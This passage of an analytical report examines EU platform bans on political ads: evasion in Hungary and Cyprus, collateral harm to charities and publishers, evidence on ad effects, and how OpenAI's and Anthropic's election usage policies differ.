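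Meta classified all 121 ads as political and repeatedly stopped individual ones, but the page still had at least one ad running every day for 50 days. Except after the last ad for each of the five videos, the operators followed each ad that ended with another for the same video, which received a new number in Meta's library. Of these 116 replacements, 111 appeared on the same day or the next.

Not all of the 111 replacements necessarily followed a removal by Meta's reviewers. The library shows the first and last day of an ad but often not why it ended, so some of the ads may have expired. The operators also ran up to 17 ads for one video at the same time, so that the others kept running if Meta stopped one. Their most widely seen ad reached 158,687 accounts, about twice the number of voters in the constituency, although Meta counts accounts rather than voters and estimates where people are.

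Another anonymous page aimed at the same constituency, "Not Our War", had ads removed under a content-based rule as well as the ban. It advertised a 38-second AI-generated video in which the army conscripts a young father, who is then killed. In February, Meta removed five of ten identical ads for the video for breaking its rules on violence, and left the other five running. The operators then made a shorter version that replaced the opening shot of a helicopter being brought down with footage of an ultrasound scan. Later Meta began removing the video as political. No edit could fix that, so the operators went back to the original version and reposted it more often. Only the rule on violence led them to cut anything violent, and violent scenes remained later in the shorter version.

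Meta got better at catching this page's ads. It removed one of the 70 ads the page launched in January, 175 of the 233 launched in February, and 65 of the 76 launched in March. But on February 28, just as Meta finished removing the ads for another of the page's videos, the same video appeared as an ad on a page created the day before. It ran there for almost four weeks and reached 76,831 accounts. Voltsichina and colleagues found no sign that Meta had connected the two pages.

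### What a search by name found in Cyprus

Cyprus elected a parliament on May 24, 2026. Carolan describes the results of a study of the campaign that Michael Sirivianos and Andreas Andreou did for the Mediterranean Digital Media Observatory (MedDMO). They used machine-learning tools to search the ad libraries of Meta, Google and TikTok for ads that named a party or any of the 753 candidates on the official list.

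Researchers found 887 political ads from 67 advertisers on TikTok, which had banned political ads for more than six years. The ads covered all 15 registered parties. They found at least 2,457 political ads on Meta, many of them bought by candidates through their official accounts. One candidate kept advertising after 19 violations.

A search by name misses ads that make their point without naming anyone. The 67 advertisers on TikTok may not all have been candidates, so the figures don't show what share of the 753 broke the rule. There is also no count from before the bans, so the Cypriot study shows that political ads got through but not whether there were fewer of them than before.

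The removal figures give a good idea of how hard the platforms were looking for political ads. TikTok removed a single ad in the first 220 days after the TTPA took effect, and Meta removed less than 1% of the ads while they were still running. The researchers then met both companies through an EU arrangement for raising election problems. TikTok made 631 removals in the five days after its meeting. In the 30 hours after Meta's meeting, 687 takedown notices appeared, 172 times the previous record for a single day. The whole project took two academics about a month each, working from a list of names, so the companies could have found these ads too.

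Google did much better on this test, with only one offending advertiser, which ran 15 ads. Sirivianos and Andreou attribute this to Google's identity checks, which apply to the advertiser's account. Meta asked buyers whether an ad was political but didn't check whether the buyer was a candidate.

Google's archive may also partly explain its low count. When Google removes an ad for breaking its rules, outsiders can hardly reconstruct what it said, as Liberties found in Hungary. Google did less well in Malta, which also voted in the spring of 2026. MedDMO found hundreds of election ads there that Google had labelled "Arts and entertainment" or "Travel and Tourism", according to *Four General Elections, Four Information Battlegrounds* (Cesarini, 2026). The buyer was ONE Productions, the Labour Party's media company. An identity check can confirm that ONE Productions bought an ad, but someone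 at Google still has to know that the company belongs to a political party.

### How the ads got through

Advertisers used several methods, and each defeats a different safeguard.

| What the advertiser does | What it defeats | What could still catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to declare the ad as political | The question at the time of purchase | A check of the buyer's name against lists of candidates and parties |
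| Disguises the message | A classifier that looks for politicians and election terms | The same check of the buyer's name |
| Advertises through a proxy | The check of the buyer's name | A review of the ad itself, or of who paid for it |
| Reposts an ad after its removal | The removal of single ads | Matching copies of the same video, or suspending the page |
| Moves to a new page | The suspension of the old page | Matching copies across pages |

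The Fidesz candidates in January and many of the Cypriot candidates got political ads past the bans by not declaring them as political, which takes no skill.

Advertisers can also disguise political ads. The Hungarian government put up billboards that accused "Brussels' puppets" of wanting to raise taxes and showed the face of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. It ran a nearly identical ad on Meta without her face, and Meta accepted it as non-political. The National Resistance Movement advertised a cartoon in which a fox warns animals living beside the river Tisza about a property tax. Most Hungarians would recognize an attack on the TISZA party, which shares the river's name, but a classifier that only detects politicians would miss it.

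Hunyadi and colleagues found ads with political content under headings such as "Autos and Vehicles", "Business and Industrial" and "Beauty and Personal Care". Some recruited members for Fidesz's online groups. Google assigned these labels itself, and there is no evidence that the advertisers chose or sought them. Google also put identical ads under different headings and moved some older ads out of its "Political" category. The researchers suggest that its software may be inaccurate, particularly in a small language like Hungarian, or that Google may have wanted to narrow the category.

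Proxies get around the safeguard that would have worked best against the candidates. The National Resistance Movement was not on any ballot, although one of its founders was on the Fidesz party list. Other buyers hid their identities. On March 30, 2026, someone created a Facebook profile for a "Károly Spingler" with a photograph of a Russian businessman, and within days it had launched at least 34 ads against TISZA or in support of the government. At least 6.8 million users saw them before Meta removed many of them, according to Liberties. In Cyprus, five anonymous operations ran more than 450 political ads in the last weeks of the campaign, and one of them spread invented poll results just before the vote, according to MedDMO's *Anonymous third-party paid political advertising in the Cyprus 2026 parliamentary elections* (2026). Some of the operations replaced their accounts after the platforms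 acted against the old ones.

Political ads are much harder to catch when a proxy runs them and their message is disguised. The fox cartoon named no politician and its advertiser was not a party, so neither a list of names nor a search for political words would have caught it. Someone who knew Hungarian politics had to watch it and decide what it meant. In a case like this, the company has to judge what the ad says, even though a ban on political ads was supposed to be simpler than that.

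Reposting is different because Meta's reviewers had already made the difficult decision that the video was political, and recognizing an identical copy requires no further judgement. Voltsichina and colleagues conclude from the pattern that Meta treated each new ad as a new case and never acted against the page as a whole. This weakness comes from how Meta enforced its ban and would have undermined a content-based rule just as badly. Matching copies would have made evasion harder for the operators of "Not Our War", but it wouldn't have solved the problem completely, since they had already re-edited a video when they had a reason to.

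Some campaigners left the advertising system. Journalists at the Hungarian news site Telex found a network of about 2,000 fake Facebook pages and profiles that liked posts by Fidesz politicians. Other campaigners offered money to influencers on TikTok. TikTok's ban covers paid influencers in principle, but the payments don't pass through TikTok.

### How the companies responded

The companies have said little about these findings. Meta did not answer Carolan's questions about the Cypriot study, but it acted on many complaints during the Hungarian campaign, usually within a day, and within an hour or two on election day. Political Capital reported 1,739 items to Meta, which removed 73% of them but only 61% of the reported ads. The institute also emailed Google about 15 government-petition ads that it considered substantially identical to ads Meta had removed after a report. Google did not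 reply in writing and removed none of them.

When Political Capital reported 105 accounts that seemed to be working together, TikTok replied that it had found no current violations. It gave no explanation, so the researchers couldn't tell how closely it had looked. Because the complaint was about coordinated accounts, TikTok's response doesn't show whether its ban on political ads worked in Hungary. TikTok has published figures on the election-related videos and fake accounts it removed there, but Liberties warns that outsiders can see too little of the platform to know whether it carried few political ads or researchers failed to find them.

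The European Commission has opened proceedings against TikTok over how it enforces its ban on political ads, partly because of concerns about paid campaigns before Romania's cancelled presidential election. In Cyprus, police are questioning 27 people about more than 100 posts and ads, according to Cyprus Mail's *Police question 27 over election-day social media posts* (2026). Their investigation concerns a national law against campaigning just before an election, not the platforms' bans, but the police can pursue someone who abandons one page and opens another. Hungary had no working authority to enforce the TTPA against advertisers during its campaign.

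### Who stopped and who carried on

Lakmusz checked the TISZA opponents of the four Fidesz candidates who advertised most in January and found that none had paid for an ad. Meanwhile, anonymous pages, some posing as supporters of opposition parties, ran hundreds of ads in one constituency. This is the worst pattern for a ban in the cost model, because honest users give up their benefits while harmful users continue.

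Political advertising in Hungary clearly fell after the ban. Of the 106 Fidesz candidates, 92 ran no ads in January, and some of the proxy organizations that had spent heavily before the ban disappeared from the ad libraries along with the parties. Evading the ban took repeated effort, because operators had to keep launching new ads and Meta interrupted many of them. Even so, a page with five cartoon-style videos advertised every day for 50 days. Researchers cannot calculate e, the share of harmful users who carry on, from any of these studies, because they can count the ads they find but not the advertisers who gave up.

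## What legitimate activity did the advertising bans remove?

Meta's European ban covers "social issues" as well as parties and candidates. *Prohibiting social issue, electoral and political ads in the EU*, a Meta guide for advertisers, defines social issues as heavily debated topics that may influence an election or relate to existing or proposed laws. Most charities work on at least one of the eight topics it lists, which are civil and social rights, crime, the economy, environmental politics, health, immigration, political values and governance, and security and foreign policy.

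An ad may touch on these topics as long as it doesn't discuss, debate or advocate. Meta illustrates the difference with examples like these:

| Topic | Meta refuses | Meta accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Health | A question about the future of public healthcare | An invitation to visit a clinic |
| Immigration | A call to support refugees | An invitation to watch a film about life in a refugee camp |
| Environment | A question about how to tackle climate change | An ad for solar panels that cut energy bills |
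| Civil rights | A call to demand equal rights for women | A notice that a civil rights exhibition opens on Monday |

A company can therefore advertise solar panels, but an environmental group can't run an ad asking how to tackle climate change, even if the ad takes no side.

Meta drew this definition broadly in 2018 so that more advertisers would have to verify their identity and run their ads openly, according to *How (and why) to fix political ads in the EU* by Who Targets Me, a group that tracks political advertising. The broad definition did far less damage under that system, because a charity that fell within it only had to complete the checks and add a label. Under the ban, the charity can't run the ad at all.

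Twitter had to make the same distinction in 2019, and its ban was narrower. Its policy allowed "cause-based" ads, so a group could still pay to raise awareness of climate change. But the group couldn't target the ad by postcode or political leaning, and a business couldn't use such ads mainly to push for legislation.

Google's European ban has no list of social issues either. *Update to Political Content policy (September 2025)* (2025) adopts the TTPA's definition of political advertising and extends it to ads that feature a party, an officeholder or a candidate for national or European office. Public authorities can apply for an exemption for official information.

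The European Fundraising Association (2025), which represents charities' fundraisers, argues that Meta's ban went further than the law because the law doesn't cover donation appeals, advocacy campaigns or petitions. The association is probably right about most donation appeals, but the law also covers messages designed to influence legislation, which could easily include a petition for a new law.

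### Charities, newspapers and a theatre

Much of the evidence about charities consists of forecasts. The European Fundraising Association reported that 73% of Swedish associations expected the ban to harm their campaigning and fundraising, and noted that it would start just before the end-of-year appeals. Philea (2025), which speaks for foundations, expected Meta to remove the vast majority of civil society ads. Who Targets Me warned that Médecins Sans Frontières, UNICEF and the Red Cross would lose a way to raise money for Gaza. All three forecasters opposed the ban, and none of these statements measures the donations that charities later lost.

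News publishers have had ads rejected. CJR's *Meta's Ban on Political Ads in Europe Unsettles Newsrooms* (2025) describes the ban's effects on three French publications. Meta blocked every campaign run by the Catholic daily La Croix, which relied on the ads to find subscribers. Like many outlets, La Croix had obtained Meta's certification for political and social-issue ads because it expected this to keep it within the rules. When the ban began, Meta's system automatically filtered out certified accounts, and La Croix got its ads back after giving up its certification. Meta also abruptly halted campaigns by the quarterly XXI, which belongs to a smaller group. XXI's marketing director said that one flagged ad could paralyse a whole account. The marketing lead at Vert, which covers ecology, objected that a newsroom can cover an issue without endorsing anything.

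Immediately after the ban, Meta approved no ads from the Croatian fact-checking site Faktograf. The site later got campaigns running again by changing its approach, according to SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta's Political Ad Ban*. Most of its ads about Croatian and European politics now pass, but Meta rejected all those for articles about Donald Trump's threats towards Greenland, even though it had introduced the ban in response to a law about European elections and legislation.

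In September 2026, Meta refused ads for a Virginia Woolf play in Spain because they related to feminism, according to a Guardian headline shared by Moskovitz (2026). Yet Meta's guide allows an ad for a civil rights exhibition, and an ad for a play seems very similar.

Some of these cases are overbreadth and others are false positives. Meta applies its rule correctly when it refuses a charity's ad seeking support for refugees, so an appeal against the decision can't help the charity. Its refusal of a French magazine's ad for a gardening story, which CJR also reports, is a mistake that an appeal can correct. Who Targets Me says that Meta's systems also mistake solar installers for political advertisers, along with musicians and authors, whose ads run under their own names and so resemble a candidate's.

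### Who loses most

Small campaigns have good reason to want online ads. *Political Advertising Online and Offline* (Fowler, Franz and colleagues, 2020) compared Facebook and television advertising by American candidates in 2018, from Congress down to state legislatures. Many more candidates advertised on Facebook than on television, particularly in less prominent races. Travis Ridout, one of the researchers, said in Washington State University's *Facebook political ads more partisan, less negative than TV* that social media can help challengers and little-known candidates with few resources. The study shows who uses the ads, but it doesn't establish that the ads win votes.

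Unpaid posts are a poor substitute for paid ads in a local campaign. Before the bans, a council candidate could spend a few hundred euros to show an ad only to adults in the right district. The platform's algorithm decides who sees an unpaid post and when, so it may reach people who can't vote for the candidate, or reach voters a week after the election.

Denk, a Dutch party that mostly represents minority communities, lost a more specialized tool. It had paid to reach Facebook users interested in Arabic pop music, Turkish television dramas and couscous, according to Bloomberg's *Dutch Far Right Gets Unexpected Boost From AI, Political Ad Ban* (2025). Bilal Gacha, the party's head of communications, complained that the level playing field Meta had created online had now "completely disappeared". But Denk might have lost some of this targeting even if Meta had kept selling political ads, because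 the TTPA restricts the use of data about ethnicity to choose an audience, and an interest in Turkish dramas can stand in for ethnicity.

Centre-left and centre-right parties accounted for at least half of the spending on Meta in eight of the ten EU countries that AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google’s political ad ban* (2025) covers. Parties with a larger share of the spending also tended to have a larger share of the vote, mainly because big parties have more money, so a ban could narrow the gap between rich and poor parties. But AlgoSoc also found that parties for pensioners, animal rights and particular regions used targeted ads to find their voters, and these parties have fewer alternatives.

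Germany's far-right AfD had little paid advertising to lose from the ban. In the three months before the 2025 federal election, parties and other political advertisers spent about €14 million, and the AfD accounted for 2.75% of spending on the major platforms, according to Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026). The Greens spent around ten times as much as the AfD, and the main centre-right and centre-left parties each spent about five times as much. Who Targets Me argues that the ban therefore shifted campaigning towards unpaid posts, where platforms reward emotional content and the AfD does well.

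Dachwitz (2026), in *Mit ihrem Verbot helfen Meta und Google der AfD* ("With their ban, Meta and Google are helping the AfD"), makes a similar argument but also reports that campaigners in three German states said political communication had not become poorer. They had moved money to regional media and cinemas and gone back to posters and public events. Before the ban, algorithms had also influenced paid advertising. Research cited in *The direct democracy paradox* (2025) found that Meta's system favoured populist parties' ads in Germany's 2021 election.

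In Hungary, the government and its allies had paid for 87% of the advertising that the ban removed, while the opposition had spent little. Some people in the opposition and civil society told Who Targets Me that a ban would help them. The group replied that algorithms and paid influencers would spread Orbán's message anyway, and that the opposition would be less able to buy ads in response.

The opposition won, so the ban didn't keep Orbán in power. The ban may have helped the opposition a little, but we can't tell from one election how much the loss of ads mattered compared with everything else that turned voters against him. Fidesz didn't lose all its advertising either. Hunyadi and colleagues found that its supporter networks ran more than 4,000 recruitment ads on Meta after the ban.

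### What the ads do to voters

When Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, announced Twitter's ban on political ads, he warned that internet advertising could be used to "influence votes to affect the lives of millions". In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) tested how much such ads influenced the 2020 American presidential election. They recruited 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users and, for the last six weeks of the campaign, replaced the political ads in the feeds of randomly chosen groups with other ads. Facebook users who kept their political ads saw an average of 23 a week.

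Removing the ads had no detectable effect on turnout, vote choice, opinions of the candidates, political knowledge, polarization or trust in the election. It also had no detectable effect on campaign donations, although 46% of the presidential ads that Facebook users saw asked for money. Most of these ads went to people who already supported the candidate, so there were few people to persuade. Meta worked with the academics on the study but could not block the results.

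The ads could still have been worth buying, because they were cheap. The best estimate was 14 net votes per $1,000 spent on presidential ads, with a plausible range from about minus 1 to 30. An earlier study estimated television's return at about six votes per $1,000, which is within that range.

A presidential race is also a hard place to change minds, since nearly everyone already has an opinion of the candidates. Allcott and colleagues compared their result with experiments in other elections:

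| Election | Ads tested | Votes per 1,000 ad views | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president, 2020 | All political ads on Facebook | 0.35 or 0.93, depending on which ads count as presidential | 0.20 or 0.50 |
| US state legislature, 2012 | Ads for a candidate | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Texas Republican primary, 2014 | Ads for a candidate | 0.70 | 1.28 |
| Berlin, 2016 | Ads for the centre-right CDU | 0.92 | 0.66 |
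| US House, Florida, 2018 | Ads for Democrats | −0.38 | 7.96 |
| Mexican municipalities, 2018 | Ads about how incumbents had performed | 23.09 | 14.21 |

Researchers usually treat an estimate as more than chance only if it is at least about two standard errors from zero, and none of these estimates is that far. The Mexican estimate is by far the largest, however, and comes from local elections in which ads gave voters information about incumbents. If it is even roughly right, political ads can matter far more in a local race than in a presidential one.

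If political ads have little effect on voters, banning them does little harm to campaigns and gives voters little protection. In a US experiment, removing every political ad from people's feeds made no detectable difference, which also undercuts the claim that the ban gave the AfD much of a boost. The experiment has little bearing on charities, because a refugee charity that can't find donors loses money whether or not its ads affect votes.

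### The missing records

The bans also deprived researchers of much of their evidence. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (2026) drew on more than 110,000 ads from Meta's library, run by 968 candidates and 453 parties during the 2024 European elections. Nobody can assemble a comparable collection for an election under the ban, because Meta attaches spending and sponsor details only to ads it classifies as political. When a political ad runs despite the ban, the public learns less about it than when Meta allowed such ads. Meta does label some ads after they have run, which reveals what they cost but comes too late to limit their reach.

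Google provides even less information. Arning reports in *To Ban or not to Ban* that Google's ad library doesn't list breaches of the ban, so the rights group Liberties couldn't establish whether paid political ads ran on YouTube during the Hungarian campaign.

In September 2025, Google's transparency site also stopped showing past political ads from all 27 EU countries, removing access to seven years of records, according to 404 Media's *Google Just Removed Seven Years of Political Advertising History from 27 Countries*. The site had shown how much each ad cost, whom it targeted and which party or candidate it supported. In August, Google had promised that old election ads would stay publicly accessible in its general ad library, "subject to retention policies". Even if some of the ads remained there, people could no longer select a country and see its political advertising.

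These archives themselves resulted from a ban. In *Deletion of Jim Gavin ads shows we can't rely on big tech* (The Irish Times, 2025), Liz Carolan recalls that Facebook and Google suddenly stopped political ads in Ireland before the 2018 abortion referendum, after reports that foreign groups were buying them. The companies then introduced identity checks and public archives. The Irish records later covered two general elections and two presidential campaigns, among other votes.

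Meta keeps political ads for seven years, so its earliest EU records were due to start expiring in April 2026 anyway, according to Who Targets Me's *The disappearing ad library*.

The TTPA provides for a public European database that would keep each online political ad for seven years after it last ran. The Commission planned to open it in April 2026 at the earliest, and Liberties was still pressing for it after Hungary voted that month. Until the database works, researchers depend heavily on what advertisers report about themselves. AlgoSoc checked 65 campaigns on a Dutch disclosure site in 2025 and found that only 43 had disclosures listing the media used. The disclosure for the largest, a €2.4 million campaign by the party D66, did not list them.

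### The companies' reasons and the critics' answer

Google announced its withdrawal in November 2024 (Kroeber-Riel, 2024, *An update on political advertising in the European Union*). It blamed the TTPA for "significant new operational challenges and legal uncertainties" (quoted in Cnam, 2025). Meta gave much the same reasons and added that limits on targeting would make ads less relevant to viewers.

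The technical complaint has some substance. Sifaoui (2025), in *Political Advertising After the TTPA*, argues that the companies built their systems to predict who will respond to an ad, not to record why each person saw it. Supplying that record would mean rebuilding much of those systems, so leaving the market was a rational choice. Who Targets Me partly blames the EU. It thinks lawmakers should have required only transparency and identity checks, which Meta largely had already, and not regulated targeting.

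The complaint about unclear definitions is weaker, since Meta still has to decide which ads to refuse. The ban does spare Meta from building a compliant product, and Who Targets Me believes the company gives up little revenue. The ban hurts charities and small publishers much more. Dachwitz also suspects Meta of using the ban to remind politicians how much they depend on Facebook.

Who Targets Me proposes that regulators heavily fine platforms that ban political ads but carry them anyway, while tolerating honest mistakes by platforms that accept such ads and label most of them. This could bring Google and Meta back into the political ad market. But a company that kept its ban might refuse even more ads from charities and newspapers, because that would be the surest way to avoid the fines.

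## Why do OpenAI and Anthropic now have different rules for election campaigns?

Google's and Meta's bans take effect when a campaign tries to pay for an ad. An AI developer can intervene earlier, while the campaign is still writing the ad. In early 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibited political campaigning. Anthropic has since dropped its ban and now mainly prohibits deception, while OpenAI still forbids mass campaign messages, including honest ones.

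### What AI developers prohibited in 2024

Klyman surveyed the usage policies of 30 AI developers as of April 2024 and counted 127 distinct uses that at least one of them prohibited. Anthropic's policy prohibited 69 of these, more than any other developer's. OpenAI's prohibited 46, and the Technology Innovation Institute's, in the United Arab Emirates, prohibited six, the fewest. A policy with more restrictions doesn't necessarily forbid more, because one broad restriction can cover the same uses as ten narrow ones.

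Some of the restrictions concern what the model produces: 26 policies prohibited misinformation, for example, and 26 prohibited harassment. Others concern what people do with the model. Sixteen developers didn't let customers use it to build a competing service, and five restricted automated posting online. Some rules also kept an industry from using the model for much of its work, so a weapons manufacturer couldn't use it to make weapons.

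Nine of the 30 developers explicitly prohibited political content such as campaigning or lobbying. All nine were startups, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity and the image company Midjourney. Amazon, Google and Meta had no such rule.

Klyman found that developers rarely explained how they enforced their policies, so the survey can't show how much campaigning the nine bans stopped. Enforcement is harder when a cloud company such as Amazon sells access to several developers' models, because each model comes with different rules. Klyman found little evidence that cloud companies had built systems to enforce all the different rules.

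### How Anthropic gave up its ban

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) prohibited businesses from using the company's models for political campaigning or lobbying. The rule covered targeted campaigns to influence elections or referendums, and all political advocacy. Because it addressed businesses, it may not have applied to a volunteer for a council candidate.

In June 2024 Anthropic extended the ban to everyone and broadened it. Nobody could use Claude to promote a candidate, a party or an "issue or position", or to ask for votes or money for a political group. The volunteer's fundraising text clearly broke this rule. Read literally, the rule also prohibited a student's essay against the death penalty, because the essay advocates a position. The equally broad ban on lobbying would have covered a resident who wanted help persuading a legislator to save a bus route.

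Anthropic replaced its ban in September 2025. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) explains that the company had considered a broad ban appropriate because the risks of AI-generated content to democratic processes were unknown. Users had since told the company that the ban also limited policy research, civic education and political writing. The new policy prohibited political uses that were deceptive, disrupted democratic processes or targeted voters.

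Anthropic decided that narrower rules could deal with the original risks and do less damage to legitimate work. It still described those risks as prominent, so it wasn't relying on evidence that they had turned out to be small.

The rule on targeting was still a use-domain ban. It prohibited "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data", according to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026). If a campaign knew that one voter had complained about potholes and another about school buses, it couldn't use Claude to write them different letters based on those complaints, even if both letters were true.

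Anthropic's current policy, which took effect on November 12, 2026, no longer contains that rule. The American midterm elections had taken place nine days earlier, so campaigns in those elections still had to follow the old version. The new version has not yet been in effect during a major American election.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications. A new section covers deceptive campaigns, both political and commercial. Anthropic had caught state-run media, governments' propaganda offices and private companies using Claude to operate fake accounts and invented news sites. The policy already prohibited this, but the rules were scattered across its sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The new section also forbids hiding who is paying for a message meant to influence public opinion.

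The end of the ban on targeting is a real change for campaigns, however. The limits that remain are mostly about data. Anthropic still forbids collecting private information without permission and inferring someone's political opinions from biometric data. A campaign can now probably use Claude to write separate appeals to nurses and teachers if those supporters gave their occupations when they signed up. But buying records of what voters did online might break the rule against tracking people without their consent.

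The current policy also contains a new statement that its rules "do not categorically prohibit use by any particular industry". A political consultancy can therefore be a customer, as long as it follows the rules on deception and data. Contracts with certain government customers can change some of those rules.

Anthropic also gave itself more discretion over enforcement. According to Rijo, the 2025 policy let the company suspend a customer if it learned of a violation, while the new one lets it do so if it suspects one. The company can also now respond with just a warning. A provider enforcing a rule against deception may often have only suspicion to act on, because the proof may lie outside the conversation, in who is paying for a message or whose name is on it. But acting on suspicion also makes the rule less predictable for an honest campaign, which could lose access in the last week before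 an election because its messages looked suspicious.

#### How often people break the election rules

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives some idea of how many honest users a broad ban could affect. The company analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. In the United States, about 5.75% of conversations on its consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. Requests that broke its election rules made up about 0.002%, or roughly one for every 250 conversations about elections or voting.

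A rate of 0.002% among 250,000 conversations is only five conversations. The figures also leave out campaign software that other companies build on Claude, where mass messaging is more likely. Most of the election conversations were probably questions about candidates or voting, which even OpenAI's rule allows. So the ratio of 250 to one suggests that most political use is harmless, but it doesn't measure how many honest campaign messages a ban like OpenAI's would block.

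### How OpenAI kept its ban

OpenAI also began with a very broad rule, which banned any content that tried to influence the political process or was meant for use in a campaign. In March 2023 it replaced this with a list of banned uses, which covered high volumes of campaign material, material aimed at particular demographic groups, chatbots that gave information about campaigns or took a side, and products built for campaigning or lobbying.

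In January 2024 OpenAI shortened the list but kept the ban on building applications for campaigning and lobbying, saying it was still trying to understand how well its tools could persuade people with personalized messages. In October 2025 it replaced the list with a prohibition on political campaigning and lobbying.

Taken on its own, that wording would stop a campaign from using ChatGPT even to plan its budget. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, points out that OpenAI's public statement on the elections was narrower than its formal policy, because the company objected only to campaign messaging at scale and suggested that campaigns could use the tools in other ways.

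OpenAI's help article on campaigning defines political campaigning as scaled campaign messaging, so campaigns may still use ChatGPT to summarize polls, analyse data, plan events, write internal memos and brainstorm slogans that a person will deliver. They may not use it to decide which voter should get which message, run a chatbot for the public or connect campaign messages to a bulk-mailing service. The article suggests campaigns ask whether they are setting up a workflow that produces messages at scale or automates their distribution.

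This makes the ban much less restrictive for campaigns, but the definition that narrows it is in a help article, not in the policy itself. The article also says that OpenAI prohibits lobbying but doesn't define the term, so a tenants' group can't tell from the article whether it may ask for help with a letter to the city council.

#### Advertisements in ChatGPT

OpenAI began selling ads in some of its consumer products in 2026 but refused political ads for "this cycle". It said the refusal was consistent with its rules on scaled campaign advocacy.

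The ban on ads goes much further than the ban on messages. Under OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), advertisers may not take sides on public policy or contested social issues, so a charity can't advertise its views on climate policy. Advertisers also can't encourage people to vote, even without naming a candidate. Government bodies may not advertise at all, so they can't run a public service announcement about flu vaccines. OpenAI also keeps other companies' ads out of conversations that involve political advocacy or persuasion.

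OpenAI can enforce this ban more easily than the one on campaign messages. It can check who the advertiser is, and it reviews the ad and the page it links to before the ad runs. It also accepts only certain kinds of advertising, mainly for consumer products and services, so a political ad has to pass as something else. But Hungarian political ads ended up under headings such as "Autos and Vehicles" on Google, so accepting only approved categories won't keep out every political ad.

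#### The companies' reasons

OpenAI says it aims to give society time to adapt, but it sets no end date. In its election statement, it adds that campaigns, policymakers and companies are still working out norms for using AI in politics. It doesn't say what would show that they had finished, so it is hard to tell what evidence would persuade the company to lift the ban.

Anthropic once justified its own ban similarly, by pointing to unknown risks. Both companies still consider those risks serious, but Anthropic gave more weight to users who said the ban hindered legitimate work. OpenAI answered a similar concern by allowing internal campaign work while keeping the ban on messages.

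The companies' products may also partly explain the difference. Anthropic doesn't offer models that generate images, video or audio, as Bernard notes, so nobody can use Claude alone to make a realistic video of a candidate confessing to a crime. OpenAI's tools can produce images and video, and its ban on scaled messaging covers both. That ability could make a permissive policy riskier for OpenAI, although neither company has given this as a reason.

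### Five requests under both policies

The table applies the current wording of both policies to five requests from a campaign. It shows what the rules permit, but a model may still refuse a permitted request or carry out a forbidden one.

| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic | What the wording leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| A speech for the candidate to deliver | Yes | Yes, if it is truthful | Whether OpenAI would object if the campaign later emailed the speech to its supporters |
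| A fundraising text for mothers on the campaign's list | No, even if a person reviews each message | Yes, if it is truthful and doesn't conceal that AI wrote it | Which personal data Anthropic would let the campaign use to find the mothers |
| A campaign chatbot that answers voters' questions | No | Yes, if it tells people that they are talking to an AI | Whether OpenAI's ban covers a chatbot from a neutral group that explains each candidate's positions |
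| A truthful email to 50,000 voters | No | Yes, if it doesn't conceal that AI wrote it | Whether Anthropic counts a missing AI label as concealment, and whether it treats email to strangers as spam |
| A fake endorsement from a local celebrity | No | No | Whether OpenAI makes an exception for obvious satire, as Anthropic does for clearly disclosed parody |

The companies agree about the speech and the fake endorsement but disagree about the text, the chatbot and the email, which all involve honest messages that could reach many people.

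Whether Anthropic's rules allow the email depends on what counts as concealing a message's artificial origin. A campaign that signs its emails with the name of an invented volunteer is clearly concealing it. A campaign that doesn't mention AI might be too, since most readers will assume that a person wrote the email. But Anthropic explicitly requires chatbots to tell people that they are talking to an AI. It could have required a similar label on campaign emails and didn't, so it seems more likely that campaigns may leave AI unmentioned. The rule also applies only to automated messages, and a volunteer who edits the email and sends it by hand could argue that it isn't automated.

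OpenAI's answers depend on what counts as "scaled", and its help article gives no number. An email to 50,000 voters is certainly scaled and a note to three neighbours presumably isn't, but the article leaves unclear whether a message to a 60-member gardening club is. According to Klyman, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs did set a number in 2024, barring its customers from automatically posting the model's output on any public site where more than 100 people might see it. A number like that is clear, but people can get around it by dividing a mailing list into batches of 99.

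### Is scale the right place to draw the line?

OpenAI lets a campaign use ChatGPT to develop a housing policy and write it up in an internal memo, but not to write posts promoting the policy to voters. One could object that this is arbitrary, since a post might repeat the memo's claims word for word. If the memo says that the candidate will build 500 homes, it's hard to see why saying so in a post would do any harm.

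OpenAI could reply that the risk comes from scale. The few staff members who read the memo know who wrote it and can argue with it. With AI, a campaign can produce hundreds of posts overnight, each with a different tone or promise, and opponents and journalists may never see most of them.

This reply works better for some messages than for others, because OpenAI's definition covers both mass production and mass distribution. If the volunteer wants to send the same text to 4,000 supporters, AI adds very little, because the volunteer could write it in ten minutes and bulk-messaging services existed long before ChatGPT. A ban therefore prevents very little. But very few campaigns could afford to have people write 4,000 different texts, each based on what the campaign knows about the recipient, and AI makes this cheap.

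The argument from scale therefore best supports a rule against individually tailored messages. Anthropic dropped such a rule in November 2026. OpenAI's ban covers these messages but also the single text sent to 4,000 people, where the argument is much weaker.

The distinction also produces some odd results. OpenAI allows help with scripts that a person will deliver, which seems to include scripts for volunteers who phone voters. Fifty volunteers could then read the same script to 4,000 people in a weekend, but the campaign would break the rule if it texted the script to those people. OpenAI could argue that volunteers can answer questions and that the effort of phoning limits how many people a campaign can reach. But a phone call may also be more persuasive, so the text isn't obviously more dangerous.

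Schauer defends rules even when they get some cases wrong, so by his reasoning a ban on campaign messages could still be worthwhile if it were much easier to apply than a ban on deception. In one respect it is. If a text claims that the mayor voted to close the library, a reviewer at OpenAI only has to recognize that it attacks a candidate. A reviewer at Anthropic may have to find out how the mayor voted and, if the mayor later changed sides, whether the text is misleading.

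A ban on campaign messages also spares OpenAI from deciding which party's claims are misleading. Bernard notes that AI companies already face accusations from the American right that their models are biased against conservatives. Refusing to write mass messages for any campaign formally treats the parties alike, though the ban does less harm to campaigns that can pay writers.

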